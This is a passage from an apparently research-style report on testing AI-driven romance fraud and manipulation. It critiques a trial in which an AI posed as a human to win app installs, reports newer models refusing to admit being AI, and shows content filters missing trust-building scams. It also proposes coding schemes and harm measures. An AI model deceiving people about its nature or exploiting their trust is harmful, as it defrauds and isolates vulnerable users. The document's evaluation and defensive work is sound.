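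The paper calls the AI's compliance rate "significantly higher" but reports no test of the difference. The researchers could settle whether it is significant by publishing four numbers. Until they do, the result is only suggestive evidence that the AI was more persuasive, and luck may well have produced much of the gap.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, goes further and cites the 46% and 18% figures as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and obtaining compliance. That claim holds only if the statistics are reliable, the app requests were comparable, and the human partners resembled real operators.

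### Two different favours

The AI and the human also made different requests. The AI asked for feedback on a productivity app it had supposedly worked on, a project it had mentioned two days earlier, while the human suggested a puzzle game. Many people would review a friend's work as a favour but ignore a game recommendation, and an educated group might find a productivity app more useful.

The researchers told Greenberg that they used different requests because two partners asking for the same thing would have made participants suspicious. This is a sensible reason to use two apps, but not to give the AI the same one every time. The AI could have promoted the productivity app to half the participants and the puzzle game to the other half, with the human doing the reverse. The researchers could then have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the app. Without that swap, even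 a p-value of 0.001 would not have shown whether the partner or the app made the difference.

It is also unclear what counted as compliance. The paper refers to participants who complied with a request to download and try the app, while Greenberg writes that they agreed to download it. Gressel and colleagues don't explain how they checked compliance. People sometimes agree to try an app and then forget about it, and a fraudster would then lose the sale.

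### The human side of the comparison

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, although Greenberg's article describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues point out that their staff lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperate motivation, and they call the human results a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can achieve. The AI's lead over these beginners may therefore shrink or vanish against professionals.

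Real operators also have handicaps that the staff didn't have. Workers in the compounds manage dozens of conversations at once, often in a language they barely speak. A university employee with one or two friendly chats might do better. So the trial could have understated or overstated how well the average scam worker performs.

The number of human partners also matters, and the paper doesn't report it. If two or three people texted with all 22 participants, one reserved partner could have lowered the human scores considerably. The p-values account for chance differences among participants, but not for the choice of partners. Drawing conclusions about humans in general requires many partners as well as many participants.

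The trial also didn't test a human running the relationship with an AI helping with the wording, a combination scam compounds already use. Researchers would need to compare an AI working alone with a human who has that help to judge how much full automation would add to the danger. An AI could outperform an unaided human and still add little to what the compounds can do now, apart from lowering their costs.

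### What the week contributed

The trial compared AI and human partners after a week in which both followed a plan to build trust. No group received the request on the first day, so the trial doesn't yet show that a multi-day test finds something a one-session test would miss. The week of friendly conversation may have raised compliance with the AI from, say, 10% to 46%, but it's also possible that 46% of these volunteers would have installed a free app for anyone in the study who asked politely.

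The second story is plausible because of how the partners introduced themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, the instructions told participants that their partners would identify themselves as part of the study team. Participants had followed the study's rules for seven days and knew it was about to end, so some may have taken a request to review an app for the final task. But the same instructions barred participants from sending or requesting links, and according to the earlier version, the AI's request came with a shortened link, which might have put careful participants off. These features affected the absolute rates more than the comparison, since both partners belonged to the study.

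Required contact creates a similar problem. Participants had agreed to spend 15 minutes a day with each partner and would be paid for completing the week. Many wrote more than they had to, but none could drop a dull partner without leaving the study. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether participants would otherwise have kept replying to the AI after the first contact, when most real targets stop.

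Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left. The paper attributes this to reasons unrelated to the study, but elsewhere gives the reasons as time commitment or interest. A loss of interest could well be related to the partners. Because each person who left is missing from both sides of the comparison, withdrawals couldn't make one group more trusting than the other. They could still distort the result if, for example, people who found the AI tiresome were more likely to quit. Counting all ten as refusals would lower the rates to 31% and 13%.

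The researchers argue that their findings are more worrying because the participants were educated volunteers, who are probably harder to deceive than the people fraudsters usually target. They may be right about digital skills, but members of a university community also have good reason to trust a university study, and that trust wouldn't extend to a stranger who contacted them unexpectedly.

The request was also easy to grant, because a free app takes a minute to install and can be deleted afterwards. A fake investment can cost someone their savings, and Gressel and colleagues state that the 46% is not a prediction of how many people would lose money.

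### Anthropic's reply and newer models

Anthropic told Greenberg that its policies forbid using Claude to run scams or impersonate a human, and that the trial doesn't reflect its current safeguards. The model dated from early 2025 and is no longer available. The company said it has since added systems to detect fraud and a romance-scam test, which it runs before every model launch. Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of the simulated conversations in that test.

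The researchers answered that the 97% probably applies to complete scams that include the request for money, and that the friendly conversation before the request is far less noticeable. This matters because, if senior staff still asked for the money themselves, the AI would never have to write the message that reveals the fraud.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes how the company runs similar tests. Policy experts write a description of a user with a harmful aim, another Claude model plays that user, and a grader checks whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation. The results exclude the extra monitoring Anthropic applies to its products, so the full system may catch more. If the romance-scam test works the same way, a high score shows that Claude is less willing to help with a scam, but not that people are harder to influence.

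Anthropic has acknowledged a related gap in its own testing. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated.

Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-day trial with a newer model. In 2026, the researchers did retest one part of it, whether models told to pose as a human would hide that they were AI. According to Greenberg, Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it. When simply asked, GPT-5.5 admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Both admitted it when the other party objected that the deception was unethical. In the original tests, none of the three older models admitted it under any of these challenges.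 The newer results show some progress, though a trusting target is more likely to ask a simple question than to raise an ethical objection.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is the closest newer comparison of AI and human partners. It paired each participant with either a human or GPT-5 and called both "an advisor". Unlike in the seven-day trial, each participant met only one kind of adviser, so the two couldn't compete for attention, and the human advisers were themselves participants, which spread the human role across many people. But the advisers discussed factual questions in a single sitting, so participants didn't have a week to become attached to them.

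If the seven-day trial were repeated, today's models could do better or worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. They write better and keep track of longer conversations, which should make them more convincing partners, but they may also refuse the role more often or drop it when a participant objects. A fraudster could get around refusals by switching to a more permissive model, so a refusal by one company's model would be weak evidence of what the most permissive one could do.

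## How to recognise each stage in a conversation

A multi-day test produces a long chat log for every participant. To find out from the log when a partner began to isolate someone, or what the partner did after a refusal, researchers need a coding scheme, which is a list of phase markers with rules for applying them. Many developers already use software that checks conversations for harmful content, but the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested alongside their seven-day trial missed romance baiting completely.

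### What message-level filters miss

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues that contained only first contact and trust-building. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. The researchers ran the dialogues through three filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Each filter checked one turn at a time, and a dialogue counted as flagged if any of its turns was flagged. For comparison, they ran the same test on tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats, also written by GPT-4.1.

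| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers inspected the flags that filters had raised on the romance-baiting dialogues and found that every one was a mistake. One filter, for example, had classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

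Llama Guard's result is the most informative because the filter caught most of the other scams, which shows that it can recognise fraud when the wording is explicit. The other two filters look for toxic language and missed every kind of scam, so their failure is not specific to romance baiting. OpenAI's filter flagged many more romance-baiting dialogues than ordinary chats, but this may only be due to the length of those dialogues. Each has at least 210 turns, so wrongly flagging one turn in a thousand would be enough to flag 18.8% of them.

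The researchers used synthetic dialogues because they could not ethically send victims' real conversations to outside companies. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues and checked them for the required tactics, and three human experts reviewed a random 40%. Using synthetic dialogues limits the result because real fraudsters are more varied than one model following a playbook. Some become abusive or mention money early, which a filter might catch. The test also can't show whether the filters would have noticed a later request for money.

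An alternative is to read whole conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of a conversation. It reviews the conversation every five messages while nothing seems wrong and every two when the threat looks high. It identified all 83 romance frauds in one public collection and correctly classified 97.8% of the conversations in a new benchmark covering eight types of scam. These are good results, but the first collection contains only frauds, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, and a correct verdict on a finished conversation doesn't show how early the detector could have reached it.

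### Markers for each phase

The table below combines the fraud and grooming models into seven phases. In the last column, "scale" means that at least one of two published questionnaires has a similar item. The first is the questionnaire for abuse victims in Winters and Jeglic's *The Sexual Grooming Scale* (2021). The second is the Multidimensional Online Grooming Questionnaire, a 20-item questionnaire for adolescents described in *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents*. "Proposal" means that the marker comes from interviews, transcripts or reasoning, and neither questionnaire has a similar item. All the markers in the target's behaviour are proposals.

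| Phase and function | Partner's messages | Target's behaviour | Innocent explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: find out whether the target is worth pursuing | Claims shared interests; asks about family, schedule and money | Replies regularly; answers personal questions | New friends ask the same things | Scale, except questions about money |
| Change of channel: leave a platform that might detect fraud | Suggests another app | Moves; deletes the app where they met | The other app is more convenient | Proposal |
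| Trust-building: become part of the target's life | Writes daily, often at set times; shares personal details and invites the target to do the same | Writes first; confides things told to nobody else | Friendship | Scale for frequent contact; proposal for reciprocal disclosure |
| Isolation: weaken other sources of advice | Calls the bond unique; urges secrecy; draws the target away from others; discredits outside advice | Hides the relationship; cancels plans; stops consulting friends | New couples want privacy and time alone | Scale, except discrediting advice |
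| Test request: learn whether the target will comply | Asks for a small favour, or mentions an opportunity until the target asks to join | Does the favour; offers more help | Friends ask for favours | Proposal |
| Main request: obtain money or another harmful commitment | Proposes something costly; sets a deadline; makes affection depend on the answer | Agrees without checking, or delays and asks for proof | A real emergency | Proposal |
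| Continuation: obtain more | Asks for more after the target complies; explains why a promised reward is late | Pays again to recover earlier payments; defends the partner to others | Honest projects also overrun | Proposal |

Items from published scales are not necessarily good markers here. Both questionnaires concern the grooming of minors, and nobody has shown that their items work for adults or for conversations with an AI. For example, frequent contact is informative when an adult seeks out a child, but less so with a companion app, which is always available. For an app, recording who writes first and whether the AI objects when the user wants to stop would be more useful.

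Several markers need more exact rules than the table gives. For reciprocal disclosure, coders should note who disclosed first and whether the other followed. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* describes groomers revealing personal details to gain a victim's trust, so the partner disclosing first is part of the pattern. If the partner is a disguised AI, coders should record its invented details separately as deception.

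A remark should count as discrediting outside advice if it gives the target a reason to ignore whatever the adviser says next, as when a partner says that the target's sister has always been jealous. Saying that the sister has misunderstood a fee should not count, because it disputes only one point and she could turn out to be right.

To record escalation after compliance, coders need the size of each request, the target's answer and the time until the next request. Escalation is evidence of the AI's own tendencies only if the AI was free to choose what to ask for and when. If the researchers scheduled a small request for day three and a larger one for day seven, the escalation is part of their design.

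Coders should mark a behaviour whenever it occurs, even if it seems innocent. Otherwise they would be judging the partner's intentions, and two coders with different opinions of the partner would produce different data. Researchers can later find out how strongly a behaviour indicates manipulation by comparing how often it occurs in manipulative and ordinary relationships.

### Coding one day at a time

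The first decision is how much text should receive one set of codes (the unit of analysis). A single message is usually too little. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o assign 152 short texts about real romance scams, taken from Reddit, to Whitty's seven stages. The model matched the human labels for 100 of them, but for only 8 of the 28 texts about the first request for money. It assigned the other 20 to the later stage of continued requests. In one of those 20, a woman whose phone had broken had asked for a replacement, and the text doesn't show whether she had asked for anything before. Liu and colleagues are confident the model would do better with the conversation's history, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

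A day of conversation is a reasonable unit for a multi-day test. The coder reads the days in order, one at a time. For each marker, the coder notes whether it occurred that day and copies the message that shows it. The coder then submits the codes and opens the next day, without being able to go back. This is slower than reading the whole log at once, but it prevents a request on day seven from affecting how the coder codes a compliment on day two.

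Someone other than the coders should remove the final survey, the debriefing and any file names that reveal the experimental group, so that the coders stay blind to the outcome and to the AI's instructions. After coding a relationship, the coders can guess which group it came from. If their guesses are accurate before any request has occurred, the researchers should check whether the clue was the manipulation itself or something irrelevant, such as a difference in writing style.

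At least two people should independently label the stages in a shared sample of conversations. A single psychologist labelled the stages in 75 chats for *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming*, so it is unclear whether another psychologist would have labelled them the same way.

Percentage agreement is a poor measure for rare markers. Suppose two coders each read the same 1,000 days and each find a request for secrecy on 20 of them, but only 10 of those days are the same. They agree on 980 days, or 98%, mainly because secrecy is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

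κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each coder marked 20 days at random. In this example *p*ₒ is 0.98 and *p*ₑ is about 0.961, so kappa is 0.49. Kappa is a fairer measure here than the 0.98 agreement because each coder missed half of what the other found. Researchers should calculate kappa for each marker separately, before the coders discuss their disagreements. A marker with low agreement needs a clearer rule, and should be dropped if that doesn't help.

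### Checking an AI judge

A trial with hundreds of participants would produce more text than people can reasonably code, so a language model would have to code most of it, and researchers would need to know how closely it matches human coders. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used models to turn 11,573 scam reports into sequences of actions by the scammer and the victim. When people checked the paper's AI judge on 199 actions, they agreed with it on 92.0%, with a kappa of 0.774. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. The result is respectable, but a model had already extracted and summarised the actions, and raw chat logs are messier.

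Agreement between two models is weaker evidence. *StagePilot* (2026), which simulates grooming conversations, used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assign about 1.1 million lines of chat to six grooming stages, and kept only the 60% on which they agreed. Two models can make the same mistake, and discarding the disputed lines probably makes the stages look more distinct than they are.

Scores on the *Agentic Relationship Harm* benchmark (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) can depend heavily on the judge. The benchmark has 110 prompts at five levels of difficulty, from direct emotional pressure to multi-step financial grooming. In half the prompts, a user wants help manipulating someone, and in the other half, a user wants help with a relationship that may be harming them. The benchmark measures whether an AI will assist a human manipulator and whether it will protect a possible victim, but not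 how the AI treats the person it is talking to.

Its codebook is still useful for a multi-day test. Six labels describe tactics: emotional manipulation, isolation, financial grooming, identity deception, moving to another platform and exclusivity. Four others cover misuse of an AI agent's abilities, such as remembering a target's weaknesses or scheduling follow-up messages. The last three mark a response as harmful, protective or a refusal.

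Llama 3.2, a small open model, gave harmful help on 69% of the manipulators' prompts, according to the main judge, GPT-4o-mini. Tan and colleagues then added a filter that blocked responses with high harm scores, and the rate fell to zero. But they used the same judge's scores to filter responses and to measure the filter's success, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful responses after filtering, which is better evidence.

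A simpler safeguard, a general instruction to be safe, reduced harmful help only slightly according to GPT-4o-mini but by about half according to GPT-5.4. Without the instruction, the two judges found harmful help in 39 and 40 of the 110 responses. With it, GPT-4o-mini found 34 and GPT-5.4 found 20. (The paper labels the second judge's figures as covering only the manipulators' prompts, but they correspond to whole numbers of responses only if the total is 110.)

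Three people labelled 60 responses. They agreed closely on refusals (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90) but much less on harmful help (0.49), which shows that harmful help is hard to recognise. Tan and colleagues don't report how well the judge agreed with these people, so the human labels don't establish how reliable the judge is.

The benchmark also has a multi-turn test, with one set of 12 short conversations and another of 40. In the larger set, the unfiltered model gave harmful help in 6 of the 20 manipulators' scenarios. That rate is lower than for single prompts, but the scenarios were different, so it doesn't show that a longer history makes the model safer. A few turns of staged conversation also differ greatly from a relationship that develops over several days.

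Coders should mark what a partner does and ignore tactics that the partner only discusses. In one of the benchmark's errors, a user asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that nobody else understood them. The model sensibly explained the warning signs, but the judge labelled the answer as exclusivity, so a version of the filter blocked it.

To check a judge for a multi-day test, people should code a random sample of days that were not used to write the judge's instructions. The sample has to include days the judge did not flag, because flagged days can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. The judge should also be a different model from the one that played the partner.

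### Ordinary relationships as controls

Accurate coding shows only that a behaviour occurred, so researchers also need data on ordinary relationships. *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors* is a good model, comparing 411 adults who had experienced sexual abuse as children with 502 who had not. The second group answered similar questions about a man they had spent a lot of time with in childhood. The researchers randomly assigned them to choose a relative, a non-relative such as a family friend, or a community figure such as a teacher.

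| Behaviour | Abusive relationships | Ordinary relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Being charming or likeable | 72% | 75% |
| Paying compliments | 51% | 40% |
| Spending time or communicating often | 48% | 34% |
| Encouraging secrets | 32% | 3% |
| Separating the child from peers and family | 29% | 2% |

Charm didn't distinguish abusers from other people, even though most abusers had it. Encouraging secrets was much less common than charm, but it was reported in 32% of abusive relationships, about ten times the rate in ordinary ones. These figures rely on memory, so hindsight may have affected them. The questionnaire also lists secrecy among the behaviours that follow abuse, so the 32% doesn't show how many abusers encouraged secrets beforehand.

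The right comparison depends on the kind of relationship. Rewards such as gifts were less common among abusers (24%) than among ordinary relatives (36%), but only 6% of ordinary community figures gave them. So a companion app should be compared with other companion apps, and a disguised AI with people who become friends online. A trial also needs a group that talks to the same AI when it has no hidden goal. That group alone can't define what is ordinary, because the AI might show some of the markers even then.

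Because exploitation is rare, even better markers than questions about family can produce many false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical marker appears in 90% of exploitative relationships and 20% of ordinary ones, and 1 relationship in 100 is exploitative. Among 10,000 relationships, the marker would appear in 90 of the 100 exploitative ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. About 4% of these 2,070 flagged relationships would be exploitative.

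In an experiment where half the partners are manipulative by design, the same marker would be right 82% of the time. Reporting only that figure would make the marker look far more useful than it would be on a real platform. A marker found in 30% of exploitative relationships and 2% of ordinary ones would do better on the platform, where about 13% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 70% of the exploitative relationships.

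### From single markers to sequences

Combining markers should reduce false alarms, because several markers together are less likely to have an innocent explanation than one. Suppose a second marker also appears in 90% of exploitative relationships and 20% of ordinary ones. If the two markers occur independently within each group, 81 exploitative relationships and 396 ordinary ones have both, so 17% of the flagged relationships are exploitative. But markers often have a common cause. A new couple, for example, may keep their relationship private and also see less of their friends. If 60% of the ordinary relationships with the first marker also have the second, 1,188 of them have both, and only 6% of the flagged relationships are exploitative.

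The order of events may add information. Many friends ask for a favour, and many criticise someone's relatives, but few start criticising the relatives the day after a relative has advised against the favour. Researchers can look for such patterns with a table of transitions, which shows how often each phase follows another. In the invented example below, the first number in each cell is for manipulative partners and the second is for ordinary ones. The rows don't add up to 100% because a single day can contain several phases.

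| Phase on one day | Trust-building next day | Isolation next day | Request next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-building | 90% / 90% | 10% / 4% | 5% / 4% |
| Isolation | 90% / 80% | 40% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| Request, refused | 95% / 60% | 30% / 5% | 25% / 4% |
| Request, granted | 80% / 80% | 15% / 5% | 40% / 6% |

If real data looked like this, an observer would learn little from the days of trust-building and much more from how the partner reacts to the target's answer. This would fit the offenders who went back to reassuring a child who resisted, and the fraudsters who asked for more after a first payment. But the clearest evidence would then come only after the first request, when a warning may be too late.

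Existing datasets can't show how often real conversations move from one stage to another. *StagePilot* kept only short sequences that ended in the same stage or an adjacent one, and used a model to write extra examples of rare transitions. Sun and colleagues divided every scam into contact, engagement and termination, in that order, so their data can't show a return to an earlier phase.

Their results show why sequence methods need a demanding test. They tested whether a model could detect that a scam was about to reach its final phase, such as a request for payment. They scored each method by AUC, here the probability that it rates a randomly chosen turn near the end as riskier than a randomly chosen earlier turn (50% is chance). A rule based only on the number of rounds so far scored 77.6%. The best model trained on the task scored 83.4%, and four general-purpose language models without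 that training scored between 63.3% and 69.9%. The trained model learned something from the content of the conversations, but counting rounds was enough to get most of its advantage over chance.

A multi-day test could easily make the same problem worse. If every request comes on day seven, a detector can succeed by learning the schedule. Researchers should therefore vary the day of the request and check that a sequence predicts better than the day number alone. They should also compare the sequence with a simple count of markers, which is easier to explain and may work just as well. They must make these comparisons on new relationships, because seven phases can occur in so many orders that some sequence will fit the original data by luck.

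The check would need many ordinary relationships. Suppose a sequence appears in 60% of exploitative relationships and in none of 100 ordinary ones. Its true rate among ordinary relationships could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if 1 relationship in 100 is exploitative, only 17% of the flags would be correct. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 ordinary relationships with no false alarms, and even then more than half of the flags could be wrong.

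## What counts as harm, and what can stand in for it

Phase markers show what a partner did, but a target can go through several phases and lose nothing. So a multi-day test also needs a harm endpoint, the outcome that researchers count as harm or as a safe substitute for it. To choose a sensible substitute, they need to know what happens to real victims.

### What victims lose

The table gives figures for 2025. The American figures cover complaints to the police and come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and the British figures cover bank transfers and come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

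| | Romance fraud | Investment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| US losses | $929 million | $8.65 billion |
| US complaints | 23,159 | 72,984 |
| UK losses | £39.2 million | £221.5 million |
| UK cases | 6,335 | 14,893 |
| Payments per UK case | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Share of UK losses returned to victims | 67% | 48% |

Romance baiting could be counted as either romance fraud or investment fraud. The FBI puts losses to fake cryptocurrency investments at $7.2 billion, but some of those frauds start on a dating app and others start with an advertisement, so the total doesn't show how much fraudsters took by building a relationship.

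Averages also don't show how unequal the losses are. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data for the third quarter of 2025. The median romance fraud victim lost $2,218, but about 11,200 victims lost $398 million in total, an average of roughly $35,500 each. Among Americans aged 60 and over, the 6% of fraud victims who lost at least $100,000 accounted for 70% of the money lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). If harm from AI manipulation follows a similar pattern, a trial could find a small average effect and miss ruinous harm to a few people.

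Most fraud goes unreported, and nobody knows how much. Older Americans reported losing $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC estimates that their actual losses were between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). The top of that range is almost nine times the bottom because the agency doesn't know how often people report large losses.

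Sources also disagree about the size of romance fraud. An FTC (2026) consumer alert puts American losses at $1.48 billion, well above the FBI's figure. (The alert has "million", an apparent typo, since losses had already passed $1.16 billion by September.) In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, cites reported losses of over £106 million for the year to spring 2025. UK Finance's total is much lower, probably in part because it leaves out gift cards, cash and card payments.

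The number of payments matters for a test as much as the total amount. A romance fraud case in Britain involves nearly ten payments, the most of any scam type that UK Finance tracks. The number per victim is probably higher, because each case covers only one account and some victims pay from several. An experiment with a single request can only represent the first of these payments.

### Warnings, lies and shame

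The FCA reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms for *Combating romance fraud* (2025). In 42% of them, the victim gave the firm a misleading explanation, often under the fraudster's influence. One victim produced fabricated documents to justify a payment. In a quarter of the cases, victims borrowed money or sold assets to keep paying. One person made 403 payments in a year and lost over £72,000.

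Some of these victims never got a clear warning, so we can't conclude from their cases that warnings don't work on someone who is in love. One told staff that a partner in the military needed cryptocurrency sent to Iraq, and showed them screenshots of the conversations. Staff dealt with this customer four times without recognising the fraud. Like Whitty's interviews, the review mostly misses people whom a warning stopped in time, so it can't show what share of customers pay after a proper warning. A trial could measure that share.

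Victims may also not know that anything is wrong. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. A questionnaire that asks targets whether their partner has manipulated them would presumably miss such people, so a test needs endpoints that don't depend on the target's judgment.

The FBI referred 38 people for suicide intervention, about 1% of those it contacted, though others may have had suicidal thoughts that nobody noticed. The FCA found one victim who had expressed such thoughts and another whom the fraudster had threatened with violence. The firms did not always respond properly. Neither organisation measured depression or trauma, so their reports show that severe distress occurs but not how common it is. The FCA adds that shame keeps many victims from reporting, so the people in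 official records may be coping better or worse than the rest.

A refund can't make up for the lost relationship, which some of Whitty's interviewees minded more than the money. Victims may also be defrauded again. In 15% of the FCA's cases, the customer had already been defrauded while with the same firm, and this figure excludes any earlier fraud through another bank.

### What a trial cannot reproduce

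Researchers can't ethically take someone's savings, even if they refund the money later, so trials use small sums that the researchers provide. UK Finance's figures imply that the average romance fraud payment is about £640, and people may think differently about that much of their own money than about a £5 bonus they received that morning.

A trial also can't include the later stages of a large loss, when a victim has borrowed from relatives and has too much at stake to admit the mistake. And participants know that a university or company is responsible for their safety, even if they don't know what the study is about.

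The lost relationship differs from the other harms because a trial that disguises its AI can cause it by accident when the debriefing reveals the deception. Researchers therefore have to prevent it rather than measure it.

### A ladder of safe substitutes

The table proposes seven substitutes, roughly in the order in which the real events occur.

| Substitute | Real harm it represents | What else could explain it | How to validate it |
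|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the contact secret | Isolation; misleading a bank or relative | Ordinary privacy; a belief that the study is confidential | Check whether people who conceal a request also respond less to warnings |
| Revealing mock-sensitive information | Identity theft; a stolen account | The information is fake, so why guard it? | Check whether people refuse to give it to a stranger |
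| Installing a harmless app | Joining a fake investment platform | Politeness; curiosity; trust in the university | Check whether it predicts giving up money later |
| Giving up part of a bonus | Lost savings | Generosity; a stake too small to matter | Raise the stake and see whether the effect remains |
| Agreeing again after a loss | Repeated payments | A gamble that still looks fair | Have a stranger make the second offer to a random half |
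| Ignoring a neutral warning | Paying despite a bank's intervention | Not reading the warning; doubting its source | Test whether people remember it and whether it works on others |
| Finding it hard to leave | Staying in a harmful relationship | Enjoyment; politeness; payment for staying | Compare what people said they wanted with what they did |

These steps don't form a single scale, since someone might hand over the whole bonus without ever hiding the relationship. Researchers should report each step separately and add them into a score only if they are correlated in the data.

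Tests of secrecy need careful design because a partner who urges participants to hide things from their families could damage real relationships. It is safer to have a study assistant check in with everyone and ask, among other routine questions, whether anybody has asked them to send money or install something. A participant who falsely denies such a request has done something close to misleading a bank, which is much stronger evidence than failing to mention a new friend to a sister.

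For the mock-sensitive information, each participant could receive an invented passcode that protects part of their bonus, so that they have a reason to guard it. Otherwise, a high disclosure rate might only mean that participants knew the passcode protected nothing.

Agreeing again after a loss seems to capture what makes these frauds so expensive. A fair comparison between partners counts everyone who talked to each one, because the people who accept the first offer are a different kind of group in each case. Suppose 100 people talk to a familiar partner and 100 to a stranger. With the familiar partner, 60 accept a losing offer and 30 of those accept a second. With the stranger, 20 accept the first and 12 of those accept a second. The familiar partner got 30% of people to pay twice, and the stranger got 12%. Counting only people who accepted the first offer would wrongly make the stranger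 look more effective, by 60% to 50%.

A count of people who ignored a warning is also hard to interpret, since people often ignore warnings. Researchers should show the warning to a random half of each group and measure how much it reduces compliance. If it cuts compliance from 30% to 15% with a stranger but only from 50% to 45% with a familiar partner, the relationship has made people less responsive to outside advice.

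Ideally, researchers would check whether any of these steps predicts actual fraud losses. Waiting to see who becomes a victim would require a very large trial. If 1 participant in 200 lost money to fraud in the following year, a trial of 1,000 people would produce about five cases. Comparing past victims with similar people whom a fraudster had tried and failed to defraud would be more practical. However, past victims may have become more careful since, and might find it distressing to take part in a study that resembles the original fraud. A questionnaire about imagined situations would be kinder than a live deception, but less realistic.

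### When trust becomes exploitable

A warm bond with an AI is not harm. Someone who feels less lonely after a month of talking to an AI may be better off, and a person who does a friend a reasonable favour hasn't necessarily been tricked. In the seven-day trial, for example, the app was free and harmless, so installing it was hardly a mistake.

Trusting someone can also be a reasonable way to save effort. If a friend's last five restaurant tips were excellent, it makes sense to try the sixth without reading reviews. Trust becomes exploitable when it no longer responds to evidence, so that the target accepts a bad offer as readily as a good one even though the difference is visible. The compliance rate for a single request can't show whether this has happened.

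### Paired requests

Researchers could instead have the partner make two requests, one in the target's interest and one against it, with the same effort, the same sum and similar wording. For example, the partner might twice suggest moving £2 of bonus money into a savings scheme. One scheme adds 50p, while the other charges a fee larger than anything it could pay out. Each has a short information page that states the terms plainly, and the partner recommends both with equal enthusiasm.

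Let *G* be the share of people who accept the good offer and *B* the share who accept the bad one. The difference *G* − *B* measures how well people tell the offers apart. Lost judgement is the fall in this difference compared with a control group:

Lost judgement = (*G* − *B*) in the control group − (*G* − *B*) in the test group

Here is how three AI partners might compare, with invented numbers:

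| Partner | Accept the good offer | Accept the bad offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI (control) | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Warm AI | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Manipulative AI | 85% | 60% | 25 points |

The manipulative AI lowers people's judgement by 35 points, while the warm AI leaves it unchanged because it makes people more willing to accept any offer, good or bad. A trial with only a bad offer would have found that both AIs raised compliance, and both might have been classified as manipulative.

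The warm AI still does harm in this example, because ten more people in every hundred accept a bad offer, which a fraudster could exploit. Researchers should therefore publish both acceptance rates as well as the difference. The difference can also mislead when acceptance rates are close to 0% or 100%. If 98% of the control group already accept the good offer, a warmer partner can hardly raise that figure, so a general rise in agreeableness would mainly increase acceptance of the bad offer and look like lost judgement.

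The method works only if people can tell the good offer from the bad one. Before the trial, researchers should show both information pages to people who have no relationship with the partner. If many of them choose wrongly, the terms are too confusing and the test would measure financial literacy. The order of the offers also matters, because someone who has just lost £2 may turn down the next offer however good it is. Half the participants should get the good offer first, and the researchers could analyse responses to the first offer separately as a check.

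Defining a person's interest is harder. If a man gives a partner £2 because he wants to help, he may know exactly what he is doing, and helping a friend is worth something to him. The problem is that the friend isn't real. Paired requests suit offers that the partner presents as good for the target, such as an investment. For gifts and favours, a better pair might vary the facts about the need, so that one appeal fits everything the partner has said and the other plainly contradicts it.

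Even a clear loss of judgement doesn't prove manipulation. An honest but badly mistaken adviser could produce the same numbers, so researchers also have to check what the partner did in the chat log. They also need the log to detect process harm, such as frightening people into accepting good offers, which this measure would miss. Losing £2 falls far short of the "significant harm" in the AI Act.

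### Dependence on an AI companion

An AI companion may never make a harmful request, yet a person can lose sleep, money and time with friends to an app that only asks them to keep talking. Researchers should therefore measure dependence as a separate endpoint from compliance.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories when asked for moments such as a bedtime conversation. Six of the relationships had ended.

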